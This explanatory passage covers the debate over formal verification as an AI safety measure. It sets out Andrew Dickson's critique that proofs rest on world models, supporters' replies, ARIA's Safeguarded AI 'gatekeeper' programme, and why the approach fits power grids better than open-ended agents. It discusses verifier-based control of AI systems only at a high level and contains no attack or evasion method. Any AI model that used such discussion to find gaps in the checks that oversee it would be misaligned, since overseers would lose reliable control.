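Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Dickson says nobody has good enough models or measurements for the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, and doubts that AI will make this work much easier in time to matter.

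Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answered its critics in early 2025. Supporters accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but reply that the model can include its own uncertainty and that a certificate at least lets others inspect the assumptions. They also point out that a powerful AI system could propose a plan or a simpler controller and the verifier would check only that, so the approach does not require a proof about every weight in a large network. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which set out to build such a "gatekeeper" for well-defined applications.

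Dickson's point about the labour of proving has weakened since 2024. That labour is now much less of an obstacle because AI systems write long machine-checked proofs, including the 2026 security proofs for 123 software libraries. The objection about models has weakened less. Vancomycert needed only a handful of equations for a well-studied drug, yet its assumptions still don't hold for the way that drug is usually given.

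How well the proposal can work therefore depends mainly on the domain. Engineers have tested models of power grids against real grids for decades, and a proof that a controller keeps a grid within its limits could be very useful. For an AI agent that negotiates with strangers by email, nobody has a comparable model of what the strangers will do or an agreed mathematical definition of harm, so a verifier would have little to check the agent against.
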